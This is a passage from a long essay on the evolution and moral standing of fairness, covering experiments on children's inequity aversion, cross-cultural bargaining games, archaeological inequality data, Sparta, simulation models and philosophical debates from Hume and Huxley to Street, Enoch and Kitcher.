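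A child gives up one treat to stop another child from getting four, but gives up four treats to refuse a division in which the other would get only one. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting the first division is worth 1 − 3α, where α measures the dislike of being behind. The child refuses if α is greater than 1/3, which is quite a modest dislike. Accepting the second division is worth 4 − 3β, where β measures the discomfort of being ahead, so the child refuses only if β is greater than 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is always below 1, so according to their formula no one should ever refuse the second division.

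Some children did, so a dislike of the gap itself is probably not the whole reason. Blake and colleagues mention that they may also have been following a rule about fair shares, or trying to look fair to the child across the table. If reputation is the reason, the child gives up four sweets now to be treated better later, as a responder in the reputation models does with a fish.

A child's refusal to get less than another child also has two possible explanations. It may show an early sense of fairness that applies only to oneself, or it may show a wish not to fall behind a rival. A child with no idea of fairness would still have reason to refuse one sweet if he minded the other child getting four. Earlier experiments by members of the same team suggested that young children's refusals come from spite. Blake and colleagues note that competition might explain why these refusals began later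 in Mexico, where more of the pairs already knew each other and may have felt less rivalry.

Some of people's aversion to unequal offers may be plain frustration, as in the animals. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an ultimatum game in which adults rejected many unequal offers from a computer, even though no other person stood to gain, but rejected such offers more often when they came from a person. Ritov and colleagues likewise report that, in comparable experiments, people react to how they fare compared with others as well as to disappointment. Most animals have not shown this additional reaction in tests.

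The difference between the three places and the other four is harder to interpret. The Ugandan children went to schools where Western teachers and researchers often visited, so they might have learned a Western norm there, though Blake and colleagues could not rule out a local reason. Children in the other four places may also begin to refuse larger shares as adolescents or adults, after the ages the study covered. None of the seven groups lived by foraging or herding, ways of life closer to those in which a human disposition would have evolved.

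Much younger children already have expectations about shares. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes a study in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet received both of two toys than when each received one. Infants of 15 months reacted similarly. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to expect equal division. But they could expect it without wanting it or being willing to give anything up for it. They may also have learned to expect it, since even 15-month-olds have seen adults hand things out several times a day.

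### Adults in different societies

*Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* describes adults, too, as strongly averse to getting less than others and less averse to getting more. Most of the early evidence came from students in rich countries, but Blake and colleagues note that people from Western industrialized societies are outliers on many measures of fairness and cooperation.

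Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, which included foragers, herders and small farmers. The selfish model predicts that proposers will offer almost nothing, and no society behaved that way. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money in some societies to more than half in others, so there was no single human standard of a fair offer.

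In their summary of research on adults, Blake and colleagues report that societies with more market exchange tend to have stronger norms of equal division, both in ultimatum game offers and in the dictator game, where recipients cannot refuse. A 2010 study by Henrich's group also linked fairer offers to membership of a world religion, though not in every game, and willingness to punish to community size.

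One explanation for the market result is that people who regularly deal with strangers need rules that work without kinship or friendship, and bring those rules into the experiment. Someone who shares everything with his cousins may have no rule for an anonymous partner. But the result is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way if communities with fair dealers attract more trade. The figures also don't show whether people actually prefer equal shares or offer them out of learned habit.

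This variation weakens the case for a fixed human taste for equal division. People could still have evolved a disposition to follow whatever sharing rule their society uses, because they could be born ready to care about shares and learn from others which shares to care about. In Binmore's theory, the rule for comparing gains is biological, and culture sets the weights that determine how much each person deserves.

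The games measure how people behave with a researcher's money. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues instead searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions. Almost all the judgments they found were favourable.

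This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that they share a sense of fairness, because only one of the seven kinds is about dividing things fairly. Another, deference to superiors, can even support unequal shares, as it might in a tribe whose chief keeps most of the meat.

### What universality can prove

The best candidate for a universal part of fairness is refusing to get less than someone else. Even if researchers eventually find this refusal in every society, it need not be a specific adaptation, a trait that selection shaped for that purpose. People everywhere carry water in hollow vessels because solid ones can't hold it. They don't need to inherit a preference for hollow ones. Refusing a smaller share may be similar. In Boston and Dakar alike, a child who makes a fuss when his brother gets more may get more himself next time. Blake and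 colleagues think the refusal is so widespread probably because it benefits people in the long run, whatever the local norms are. Children could have evolved to refuse smaller shares, or each child could learn to.

Children's rejection of unequal shares could also be a side effect of more general traits. Humans compete for status, compare quantities and resent losing to rivals, and together these traits could make a child reject one sweet when another child would get four. Selection would then have shaped rivalry, not fairness itself. This possibility is a more serious problem than cultural variation for the claim that humans have a disposition towards fairness, because all the observed behaviour could occur without a sense of fairness.

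Refusing to get more than someone else looks much less like rivalry, so it would be better evidence of a concern for fairness. But Blake and colleagues found this behaviour in only three places. The kind of refusal that more clearly expresses fairness therefore also seems to depend more on culture.

Researchers can also test evolutionary explanations by checking whether children favour the people a theory predicts they will. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) did this with 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. From the age of five, the children would rather throw something away than keep more than their share. The researchers then gave them five erasers to distribute among themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger, so that they had to discard some to make the shares equal. If kin selection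 shaped the behaviour directly, children should be more willing to let a sibling have extra, and if reciprocity did, they should favour a peer who might return the favour. The study found no sign of either preference.

That result counts against the idea that children adjust their fairness to relatedness or likely repayment. It does not rule out an evolutionary origin, because an evolved preference can persist even where it no longer brings the advantage that produced it. People evolved to like sweetness because sweet foods usually provided energy, but they also like sweet drinks that contain no sugar. Children may likewise have inherited a concern for equal shares because it once brought reliable partners, and apply it even to strangers they will never meet again. Or they may have learned at nursery school that leftovers go in the bin if there aren't enough for everyone. An experiment in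 one country cannot distinguish between these explanations.

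## Whether societies need fairness to last

People might need fair rules to live together even if they have no inborn concern for fair shares, just as drivers need to agree on a side of the road even if they have no natural preference for one. The oldest well-known argument for this is in Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930).

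### Justice among robbers

In the dialogue, Thrasymachus argues that injustice pays, at least for people who practise it on a grand scale and subjugate whole cities. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could accomplish anything if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus admits that it could not. Socrates then argues that injustice produces hatred and factions wherever it appears, so completely unjust people could never act together, and any gang that has managed a robbery must have had some justice in it.

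If he is right, people who act together need some fairness among themselves. This is a much weaker claim than that a society must be fair to all its members, because a gang's victims gain nothing from honest dealing among the robbers. Weiss, in *Socrates and Thrasymachus on Perfect and Imperfect Injustice*, argues that justice among a group's members strengthens the injustice the group does to others, without making the group itself just. Robbers who don't cheat one another can rob more travellers.

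Even the weak claim needs qualifying, because a gang may last for years on very unequal terms. Suppose ten robbers take 100 coins on each raid, and the captain keeps 46 while the other nine get 6 each. If a robber working alone would average 4 coins, all nine do better by staying. The gang still needs its members to keep to those terms. The captain could also threaten to kill deserters, but he can't watch nine men alone, so he needs a few willing supporters. Socrates's argument then applies to the captain and those few, while the rest may obey out of fear.

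The argument also does not settle whether anyone has a natural sense of justice. Shorey's notes to Plato cite the English philosopher John Locke's reply that robbers who keep faith with each other are only following "rules of convenience within their own communities."

### Foragers who restrain their leaders

Small foraging bands look like better evidence for the strong claim, because many of them treat nearly all their adult men as political equals. This is puzzling, since African great apes, human chiefdoms and kingdoms all have marked hierarchies. Anthropologists used to explain foragers' equality by their circumstances. For example, nomads can't carry much property, so nobody gets rich.

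The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that such explanations cover too few cases. He surveyed 48 societies and found political equality among settled gardeners and herders as well as nomadic hunters. He concluded that people create this equality deliberately. Followers band together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy.

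The mildest sanctions are criticism and ridicule. If these fail, people may disobey the offender, desert him, remove him as leader or expel him. In the last resort they kill him. Boehm collected reports of such killings from several continents:

- The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders.
- The Iliaura of Australia handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to a vengeance party from another people.
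- The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men.
- Among the Hadza of East Africa, one man could kill another by stealth at little risk to himself.

People who do this need not love equality. A teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville sums up the theory in the maxim that one should dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated. Each man may want to be chief but settle for equality because his fear of being ruled by someone else is stronger.

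Boehm's cases are good evidence that political equality takes work to maintain, but weak evidence that a band needs it to survive. If the Yaruro had failed to kill their chief, they might have kept living under him. Boehm notes that a whole community can readily kill someone who has no bodyguards or loyal police. Once a leader can feed a few armed men, his followers lose this sanction, but the society need not end. Levelling may help a group compete with its rivals without being necessary for its survival.

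### Unequal foragers

Many evolutionary theories assume that all humans lived in small, equal, mobile bands until farming began. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, dispute this. They first argue that recent foragers are a poor sample of ancient ones. Farmers and industrial societies have taken over many of the richest places, such as the Nile valley, and contact with states has changed the foragers who remain. The !Kung are a standard example of equality, but a report from 1928 described !Kung leaders with considerable influence. An anthropologist in the 1950s found that leaders in one !Kung area had no coercive power, but by then headmen from a neighbouring people, backed by the state, had taken control of !Kung territory.

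Singh and Glowacki also list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions. The most striking are the Calusa of southern Florida, who lived mainly on fish and shellfish. When the Spanish described them in the sixteenth century, a hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 villages, collected tribute from an area larger than Switzerland, and supported full-time priests and soldiers. Some other settled foragers kept slaves.

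This is strong evidence that foraging doesn't guarantee equality, but the evidence about the distant past is thinner. Singh and Glowacki record inequality in 17 of their 34 regions, and only two of those examples, on the Russian plain and in the Middle East, date back to before the last Ice Age ended about 11,700 years ago. For earlier periods they argue by analogy. Rich and predictable food supplies have repeatedly led to settled and unequal societies, and people were already exploiting such supplies 120,000 years ago.

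In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, David Wengrow and David Graeber propose that some Ice Age foragers deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. If so, neither arrangement was necessary for survival all year round.

Unequal foraging societies also lasted a long time. Singh and Glowacki date the Calusa from about 800 to 1550 and list unequal peoples in the Pacific Northwest over a span of more than 3,000 years. They caution, though, that social organization in every region varied greatly over time.

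The archaeologist Brian Hayden has a theory about how the powerful might keep the peace in such a place. Pacific Standard's *Conclusion* explains that, in his view, fairness in societies with some inequality is an agreement among enough of the wealthy and well-connected, who then enforce it on everyone else. At Keatley Creek, a village of large shared pit houses in British Columbia, a poor worker might have boiled fish bones for scraps while his housemates across the pit ate fillets. Those housemates, who resemble Plato's robbers except that their victims live with them, would have had little reason to think this unfair.

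### What house sizes reveal

Archaeologists can compare many more societies than anthropologists can visit, but they need evidence of inequality that survives in the ground. They often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If each boat on an island has one owner who takes six fish and one deckhand who takes four, the coefficient is 0.1. If the owners take nine and the deckhands one, it is 0.4.

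In 2009 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues studied how closely children's wealth followed their parents' in 21 small-scale societies. They counted land, livestock and possessions as wealth, along with physical strength, knowledge and social ties. Children's wealth depended much more on their parents' among herders and farmers than among foragers and people who gardened with hand tools. Parents can pass on a herd more easily than physical strength. Inequality can therefore build up over generations where the most useful kinds of wealth are easy to pass on, even if nobody decides to abandon fairness.

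Timothy Kohler and colleagues (2017) measured houses at 63 archaeological sites, assuming that richer households built bigger ones. The median Gini coefficient was 0.17 for hunter-gatherers, 0.27 for small-scale gardeners and 0.35 for larger farming societies. In Eurasia, inequality later rose well above the levels in North America and Mesoamerica. Societies became more unequal as they grew larger and more productive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inequality quickly destroys them.

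A larger project, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, used data on roughly 50,000 houses from more than 1,000 sites. In one of its papers, *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) compared how unequal house sizes were in a settlement with how long people lived there. More unequal settlements tended to last longer, though the association was weak.

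Average recorded settlement lifespans vary widely by region, from 14 years in the western European sample to 2,177 years on the American Great Plains. Part of that gap comes from dating methods. Tree rings can date a building to the year, but stone tools changed so slowly that dating a site by them can miss long periods when nobody lived there. Lawrence and colleagues therefore compared each settlement with the average for its own region.

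More unequal settlements lasted for less time in areas where all the settlements were of similar size, but they lasted longer where villages belonged to a system with towns and cities. There, the association grew stronger with the number of levels in the system. A small association remained after the researchers adjusted for region, time since the start of farming, and each settlement's size and rank. Chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 6 percent of the time.

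Inequality itself probably did not make settlements last. Each set of house measurements came from one period in a settlement's life, so the researchers could look separately at the years before and after. More unequal settlements did not last longer after that period, which is evidence against inequality helping them survive. They were also no older when measured, which is evidence against inequality simply building up with age.

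Lawrence and colleagues suggest that a third factor made towns both longer-lasting and more unequal. A large town could draw food and wealth from the villages around it through taxes or trade, which helped it through bad years and gave its richer residents more to accumulate. They couldn't tell whether towns lasted longer at the villages' expense. The title of another paper in the collection, *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (Ortman, Bogaard and Munson, 2025), is a further warning against assuming that crowding and growth must make people unequal.

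But Monte Albán and Teotihuacan in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley, and Athens were all large and long-lived, with relatively equal housing. Lawrence and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that, before the Spanish conquest, cities in Mexico and neighbouring countries lasted longer when their governments were more collective. Some kinds of fairness may therefore help cities last.

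None of this measures fairness directly. House sizes may differ because some families worked harder, so a higher Gini coefficient can be compatible with proportional fairness. A settlement can also outlive the society that built it. If conquerors killed the rulers, enslaved half the residents and kept the town going, Lawrence and colleagues would still count the settlement as continuous.

### A city of equals

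These figures may miss slaves entirely, because many slept in their masters' houses. Athens had fairly equal housing but also many slaves. Sparta is even harder to reconcile with the view that societies need to be fair to everyone, because almost the whole Spartan way of life depended on forced labour.

Spartan citizens called themselves *homoioi*, meaning equals or peers. They trained together, ate in common messes and each contributed the same amount of food. That food was grown by helots, most of them people of Laconia and neighbouring Messenia whom the Spartans had bound to the land. Historians disagree about whether to call them slaves or serfs. According to Plutarch, who cites Aristotle, Spartan officials declared war on the helots every year so that citizens could kill them without religious guilt. Herodotus reports that seven helots accompanied each Spartan to the battle of Plataea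 in 479 BC.

The system was dangerous for the masters. After an earthquake in the 460s BC, the Messenians rebelled and held out for years on Mount Ithome. Yet the Spartans held Messenia for about three centuries, until a Theban army invaded and freed it around 369 BC. The Spartans kept their helots in Laconia for generations after that.

Much like Plato with his robbers, the Greek orator Isocrates wrote that Spartan unity deserved no more praise than the unity of pirates, who also agree among themselves while they ruin other people. The Spartans fit the weak claim well because helots greatly outnumbered them, and citizens who turned on each other would have been in serious trouble.

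The decline in the number of citizens also supports the weak claim. A Spartan who could not pay his mess dues lost his full citizenship, and as fewer people came to own the land, more families could not pay. Herodotus put the number of Spartan men at about 8,000 in 480 BC. Aristotle, writing in the following century, put it at fewer than 1,000 and blamed the shortage for Sparta's fall. Historians doubt that the citizens were ever very equal in wealth, and war and the earthquake killed many of them, so inequality was not the only cause. But unfairness among the citizens seems to have weakened Sparta more than the citizens' much greater unfairness to the helots did.

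Sparta's eventual fall does not confirm the strong claim, because every other ancient state also fell, including those that treated people better. If any eventual collapse counted as confirmation, no evidence could refute the claim. A defender of the claim could also argue that helots were never members of Spartan society, so the Spartans were fair to all their members. But this argument lets the masters decide who counts as a member, and it reduces the strong claim to the one about robbers.

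He would do better to drop the claim that societies need fairness to last and say instead that unfair societies don't last as long on average, which one counterexample can't refute.

### How unequal societies could spread by failing

A computer model suggests why unequal societies might not have become rare, even if they are less stable. In *The Spread of Inequality*, Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011) simulated populations that lived off the food growing at their own sites. A site in good condition produced 20,000 units of food a year, enough for 500 people at 40 units each. Nobody limited births, so populations tended to outgrow their food supply.

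In egalitarian populations, everyone shared a shortage equally. Stratified populations had five classes of equal size. The top class was entitled to between two and ten times as much as the bottom class, and higher classes took their food first. Some simulations kept growing conditions constant, while others included bad years, which produced two thirds of the normal output, and very bad years, which produced one third.

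| | Constant conditions | Variable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian populations | Larger and more stable, fewer extinctions | Unstable, quick to go extinct |
| Stratified populations | Smaller and less stable, more extinctions | Better protected against extinction |
| Faster to fill empty sites | Stratified | Stratified |

Under constant conditions, egalitarian populations did better. A shortage affected everyone in them, so births fell and deaths rose until the population matched the food supply. In a stratified population, the upper classes kept having children while the food supply shrank, and the population's size never stabilized.

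Bad years reversed the result. Suppose a site has 500 people and no stored food, and a very bad year yields enough for 167. If everyone takes an equal share, each gets 13 units and most or all of them may die. If the upper classes eat first, about 167 people survive. But the same number would survive if the population drew lots for full rations. Saving them means leaving the others without enough food, but those others need not be the poor. The result therefore counts against equal shares in a famine, but not against an impartial procedure such as a lottery.

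Rogers and colleagues then let groups move. They started with five populations of each kind and 90 empty sites. When a population shrank too quickly, ran short of food or used up its site, 65 people left for an empty one and took their social system with them. Stratified populations ran into these problems more often, so they sent out more migrants and filled the empty sites faster. Stratification became more common as long as empty sites remained, even under constant conditions, where each stratified population was more likely to die out.

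The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. First, the model restored its five classes every year by moving people down to replace those who had died. When Rogers and colleagues removed this step, the lower classes died off one after another until only one class remained, and that population behaved like an egalitarian one. They compare the yearly refilling to a custom in which the eldest son inherits everything and his brothers sink in status. Second, they assumed that migrants rebuilt the old hierarchy in the new place, although poor people who leave because of hunger have good reason not to.

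Populations in the model also could not change from one type to the other. *Setting the Stage for Inequality*, in the Computational Model Library, describes a later model built on a replication of this one. In the later model, group members try to enforce equality themselves and may fail.

Rogers and colleagues compared their predictions with 15 archaeological case studies of the rise of stratified societies, and only two cases contradicted the predictions. They call this modest support because the comparison depended on qualitative judgments. The model is best taken as a possible explanation for why unequal societies are so common. Given that possibility, we can't conclude that societies need a feature just because most surviving societies have it, and this applies to fairness as much as to hierarchy.

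### Inequality and revolt

The complexity scientist Peter Turchin argues that inequality makes states unstable. In his theory, a growing supply of workers holds down wages while employers and landowners get richer. The number of wealthy families rises, and more people come to expect high positions than there are positions to fill. Some of those who miss out turn against the government and find followers among the poor. If the state has also run out of money, it can't buy off its opponents or pay enough soldiers to suppress them.

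In Turchin's account, as in Rogers's model, inequality produces instability, but the consequences differ because the land is full. The losers stay and fight, whereas migrants in Rogers's simulation died if they found no empty site.

The theory also gives the weak claim a larger role than the strong one. Poverty supplies the rebels with followers, but states are in most danger when the powerful turn on each other, as Plato's robbers would if they fought over the loot. On this account, a state whose elite stayed small and united could keep its workers poor for a long time.

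Revolt doesn't usually end a society either. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov traced two cycles of growth and crisis in each of England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. Crises killed or ruined many of the rich, labour became scarce, wages recovered and the process began again. England survived both the Wars of the Roses and, two centuries later, a civil war. Inequality can rise and fall in cycles within a country only if the country survives the unequal periods.

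Rogers and colleagues report that studies of inequality and conflict in modern societies have had mixed results. A study of 35 Polynesian societies found more conflict in the more stratified ones, but it counted conflict with neighbours as well as at home, and a society that fights its neighbours may be growing.

Turchin's theory does imply that rulers can't take everything. In Singh and Glowacki's account, people who control a rich fishing ground can likewise exploit their subordinates only until the subordinates would do better to leave or fight. How much this limit protects subordinates depends on their alternatives. *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality* reports simulations in which inequality evolved faster when people lost more by leaving, and reached higher levels when there were fewer other groups to join.

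Suppose a deckhand could get three fish a day on another island. If he would lose nothing by moving, the owner of his boat must give him slightly more than three of the ten fish they catch each day to keep him. If he would lose the equivalent of one fish a day by moving, slightly more than two is enough. If the owner controls the only boats that can make the crossing, the deckhand may have to stay for just enough fish to survive.

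## Whether an evolved sense of fairness has moral authority

An owner who controls the only boats off an island could keep his deckhand on starvation shares for life. Many people would call that wrong however long it lasted. Suppose they think so because their ancestors did better by resenting small shares. Some writers would take this history as support for the judgement, and others as a reason to distrust it.

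### Nature as a teacher

John Stuart Mill, in his essay *Nature* (1874), complained that people who recommend following nature confuse two meanings of the word. If nature is everything that happens, everyone follows it, and an owner who starves his deckhand follows it as closely as one who shares. If nature is only what happens without human interference, following it would rule out ploughing and medicine. Nature in this sense would also be a bad model, since storms and famines regularly kill people, which is a crime when a person does it. Like Hume, Mill thought that the sentiment of justice grew out of human conventions, not nature.

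The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley applied similar reasoning to evolution in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. Some of his contemporaries wanted to base ethics on the fact that moral feelings had evolved. Huxley agreed that they had, but pointed out that immoral feelings had evolved too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

In an introduction he added a year later, Huxley compared society to a garden, which weeds will take over if the gardener stops working. He also described the beehive as a society where everyone works according to ability and eats according to need. He joked that a thoughtful drone would become a moral philosopher. The drone would see the workers toil all their lives for a bare subsistence, without any selfish motive, and conclude that every bee had an innate and eternal moral principle.

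In *River Out of Eden* (1995), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a universe of "blind, pitiless indifference" rather than cruelty. A gene that numbed a gazelle in a cheetah's jaws would spare it great pain, but selection would favour the gene only if numbing helped copies of it to survive. Selection also produces waste. Trees in a forest grow tall to escape each other's shade, though they would get the same sunlight with far less wood if they all stayed short.

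The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin thought Huxley had the facts wrong. Huxley had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show in 1888, and Kropotkin replied in articles he later collected in *Mutual Aid* (1902). As a young man he had travelled through Siberia and northern Manchuria expecting to see animals of the same species fight over food. Mostly he saw them struggle against frost and snowstorms, and he came to believe that the species whose members helped each other did best.

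Most of Kropotkin's examples, such as pelicans fishing together in a half-circle, involve cooperation but not fair shares. His example of ants comes closer to fairness. Ants bring up food for hungry nestmates, and Kropotkin reported that they treat a well-fed ant that refuses to share as an enemy. He also thought that human society rested partly on a sense of justice, which leads people to consider the rights of others equal to their own.

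The two men disagreed about how much animals of one species compete and how much they help each other. Biologists can investigate this, and the mechanisms they study allow for both. Selection can favour reciprocity between partners, and it can also favour people who are generous to their own group but willing to kill outsiders.

Their disagreement about value is harder to settle. Kropotkin later called nature the first ethical teacher of man. But even if his observations of pelicans and ants were all correct, Huxley could reply that the drone's hive is also full of mutual aid, and that this does not show how anyone ought to live. Kropotkin's evidence does help answer the claim that fairness is contrary to human nature and therefore pointless to ask for. People can hardly have a duty to do what they cannot do, so evidence that they can share willingly matters, even though it doesn't show that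 they should.

### From "evolved" to "ought"

In the same *Treatise* in which he called justice artificial, Hume remarked that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Here is an example of such a step:

- People resent unequal shares because ancestors who resented them left more descendants.
- Therefore people ought to divide things equally.

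The conclusion does not follow, because "ought" appears in it but not in the premise. Adding the premise that people ought to do whatever helped their ancestors leave descendants would make the argument valid, but it would also justify raiding the next island if raiding helped those ancestors too. Hardly anyone who values fairness would accept the added premise once it was stated.

A better premise might be that people ought to avoid feuds. Since unequal shares cause feuds, people would then have a reason to share equally. But this argument works just as well if people learned to resent unequal shares rather than evolved to. Evolutionary theory can help predict which arrangements will cause trouble, but it can't explain why trouble is bad. Hume thought morality rested on human sentiments, which are also facts about people but can move them to act. He did not conclude that morality is an illusion.

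In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued against the idea that "good" means some natural property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved. If "good" meant "more evolved", the meanings of the words would settle whether a more evolved thing is good, just as they settle whether a bachelor is unmarried. They leave that question open, so the two expressions differ in meaning. This is known as the open question argument.

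The open-question argument also works against short definitions of fairness. Suppose two men split the proceeds of a job equally, though one of them did three quarters of the work. Someone who understands all the words can still ask whether the equal split is fair, so "fair" doesn't just mean "equal". Even if everyone accepted a definition, a person could still ask why he should be fair.

But Moore's argument doesn't rule out that goodness is a natural property. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, because the two terms differ in meaning even though they name the same thing. Likewise, "good" and the name of some natural property might differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Anyone who thinks that property is evolutionary success still has to argue for it, and the raids on the next island are a serious objection to that view.

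### Bees with a conscience

The gap between "is" and "ought" blocks an argument in favour of fairness, but it doesn't give a reason to doubt that people ought to be fair. Some philosophers try to give such a reason with evolutionary debunking arguments, which concern how people came to hold their moral beliefs.

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He supposed that such creatures would have a sense of right and wrong as real to them as ours is to us. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that believing this would destroy people's virtue. Darwin answered that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weak.

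The philosopher Sharon Street turns this kind of worry into a dilemma for moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone feels or believes about them. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that natural selection has enormously influenced human values, and asks realists how that influence relates to moral truth.

If natural selection shaped our values without any relation to moral truth, only a remarkable coincidence could have made them mostly correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

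A realist may answer that evolution led people towards moral truths, because ancestors who recognized those truths left more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. People who felt that they should return favours received more help, and so had more surviving children, whether or not returning favours was right. This explanation doesn't depend on moral truths, and it also explains why people feel much stronger duties to their own children than to strangers.

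Street rejects realism but does not conclude that nothing matters. She holds that what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on what that person values, so fairness can be fully binding for someone whose own values support it.

Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), concludes that moral beliefs lack justification unless someone finds independent evidence for them. He asks us to imagine a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that he has taken the pill, and has no other source for this belief, should stop relying on it, even though it happens to be true. Joyce thinks evolution has produced our moral beliefs in much the same way as the pill produces the belief about Napoleon.

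The argument does not apply to everything that evolution gave us. If three lions are chasing a man and two give up, he needs to know that one is still chasing him. Correct arithmetic helped people survive because it was correct, so an evolutionary explanation of why people believe it assumes that it is true. Joyce thinks morality is different, because a belief that cheating is wrong could have helped people cooperate even if nothing were morally wrong.

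Suppose someone starts with even odds that unequal shares are wrong, and then learns that his whole village thinks they are. If the villagers had a 90 percent chance of reaching this opinion whether or not it was true, their agreement is no evidence for it, and the odds stay even. If they had a 90 percent chance of reaching it if it was true but only a 30 percent chance if it was false, the odds rise to three to one. The debunker claims that our moral beliefs are like the villagers' opinion in the first case.

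Applied to fairness, the debunking argument starts from the uncertain premise that people have an innate concern for equal shares. Experiments with monkeys and children support this premise only weakly, and if there is no such concern, natural selection cannot have distorted it. But a debunker can argue from culture instead, because copying successful behavior is no better a guide to moral truth than natural selection is. In the bargaining models, islanders copy whichever demand gets them the most fish, and they may end up with five fish each or with six and four. If they later come to think their custom is right, they would think so in either case.

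The argument may also threaten impartial beliefs about fairness less than beliefs that favour one's own group. Competition between groups could have led people to share with their own side, but it gave them little reason to treat rivals fairly. Yet many people believe they should. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer similarly argued in 2012 that selection explains favouritism towards kin and friends much better than it explains equal concern for everyone's good. A debunker could answer that people merely extended a rule for their own group to strangers, but he would need to explain why so many of them, on reflection, thought the extended rule was better.

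### Why evolved beliefs might still be true

The philosopher William FitzPatrick bases a reply to the debunkers on that kind of reflection. He argues that even if evolution influenced many moral beliefs, people may have reached others by reasoning, as they do in mathematics. Selection may have given people a rough sense of small quantities, but they had to prove theorems about prime numbers themselves. Similarly, someone who resents being given a small share could ask what is wrong with it, find no answer that applies only to himself, and conclude that other people's small shares are wrong too.

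Street anticipated this reply. When people reflect on a moral belief, they test it against their other moral beliefs, and if selection distorted all of them, making them consistent will not correct the distortion. But if people take this objection far enough, they will find it hard to trust any reasoning, since they can never check all their methods at once without using some of them. The reply from reflection is more convincing where people have given up beliefs that suited them, as when a slave owner is persuaded to free his slaves.

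The moral realist David Enoch accepts that the match between evolved beliefs and moral truth needs an explanation. In work from 2010 and 2011, he offers one that does not require our ancestors to have perceived moral truths. Suppose that survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that tend to steer people towards survival, so those beliefs will often be roughly true. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because a third thing, the goodness of survival, connects the beliefs to the moral truths.

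Street and others object that Enoch defends our knowledge of moral truths by assuming one, that survival is good. If we have reason to doubt all our values, they argue, we can't take that one for granted. Enoch's defenders can point out that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. His assumption is also modest, since he only needs survival to be somewhat good. He admits that his account still involves a little luck, because selection happened to favor something valuable, but much less than if each moral belief were separately true by chance.

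Even if Enoch's explanation succeeds, it does little to support beliefs about fairness in particular. People can survive on islands where crewmates take five fish each and on islands where the owner takes six. If the value of survival vindicates the beliefs that sustain the first islands, it equally vindicates those that sustain the second. Bees raised to kill their brothers could defend their beliefs the same way. A realist might answer that different duties really do hold in a hive, but the value of survival still isn't enough to show whether a six–four split is fair.

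In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that ethics began as a social technology, not as an attempt to discover independent truths, so he doesn't need to explain how our moral beliefs could match such truths. Our ancestors cared enough about each other to live together, but not enough to do so smoothly. Like chimpanzees, they must have spent much of their time making peace after quarrels. Kitcher attributes these quarrels to "altruism failures," cases where someone ignores another person's wishes. He uses "altruism" in the everyday sense of concern for others, not the biological sense. People began to set rules for themselves, and discussed them in small bands where every adult had a say.

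On Kitcher's account, one rule is better than another if it does more to repair failures of altruism, and neither has to be measured against an ideal rule. He defines moral truth in terms of progress, so the true rules are those that people would adopt as they improved their moral code and then keep through all further improvements. The evolutionary history of these rules doesn't undermine them, because they were never supposed to describe anything outside human life.

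Kitcher's account supports fairness more directly than Enoch's does. An owner who keeps eight fish while his deckhand goes hungry is a plain failure of altruism, and a rule of sharing repairs it. But a priest could also stop the quarrel by persuading the deckhand that God wants him to have two fish. Kitcher can reasonably object that the owner still ignores what the deckhand would otherwise want, and that the deckhand had no equal say in making the rule, but this objection relies on valuing an equal say. And even if ethics is a technology for repairing failures of altruism, its original purpose doesn't oblige anyone to keep using it that way, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains.

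### Minds with another history

Fairness can bind humans on Street's view because of what they value, and on Kitcher's because of what their societies need. A mind with a different history might not share those values or needs, so the claim that fairness binds every social agent that can reason needs a different argument.

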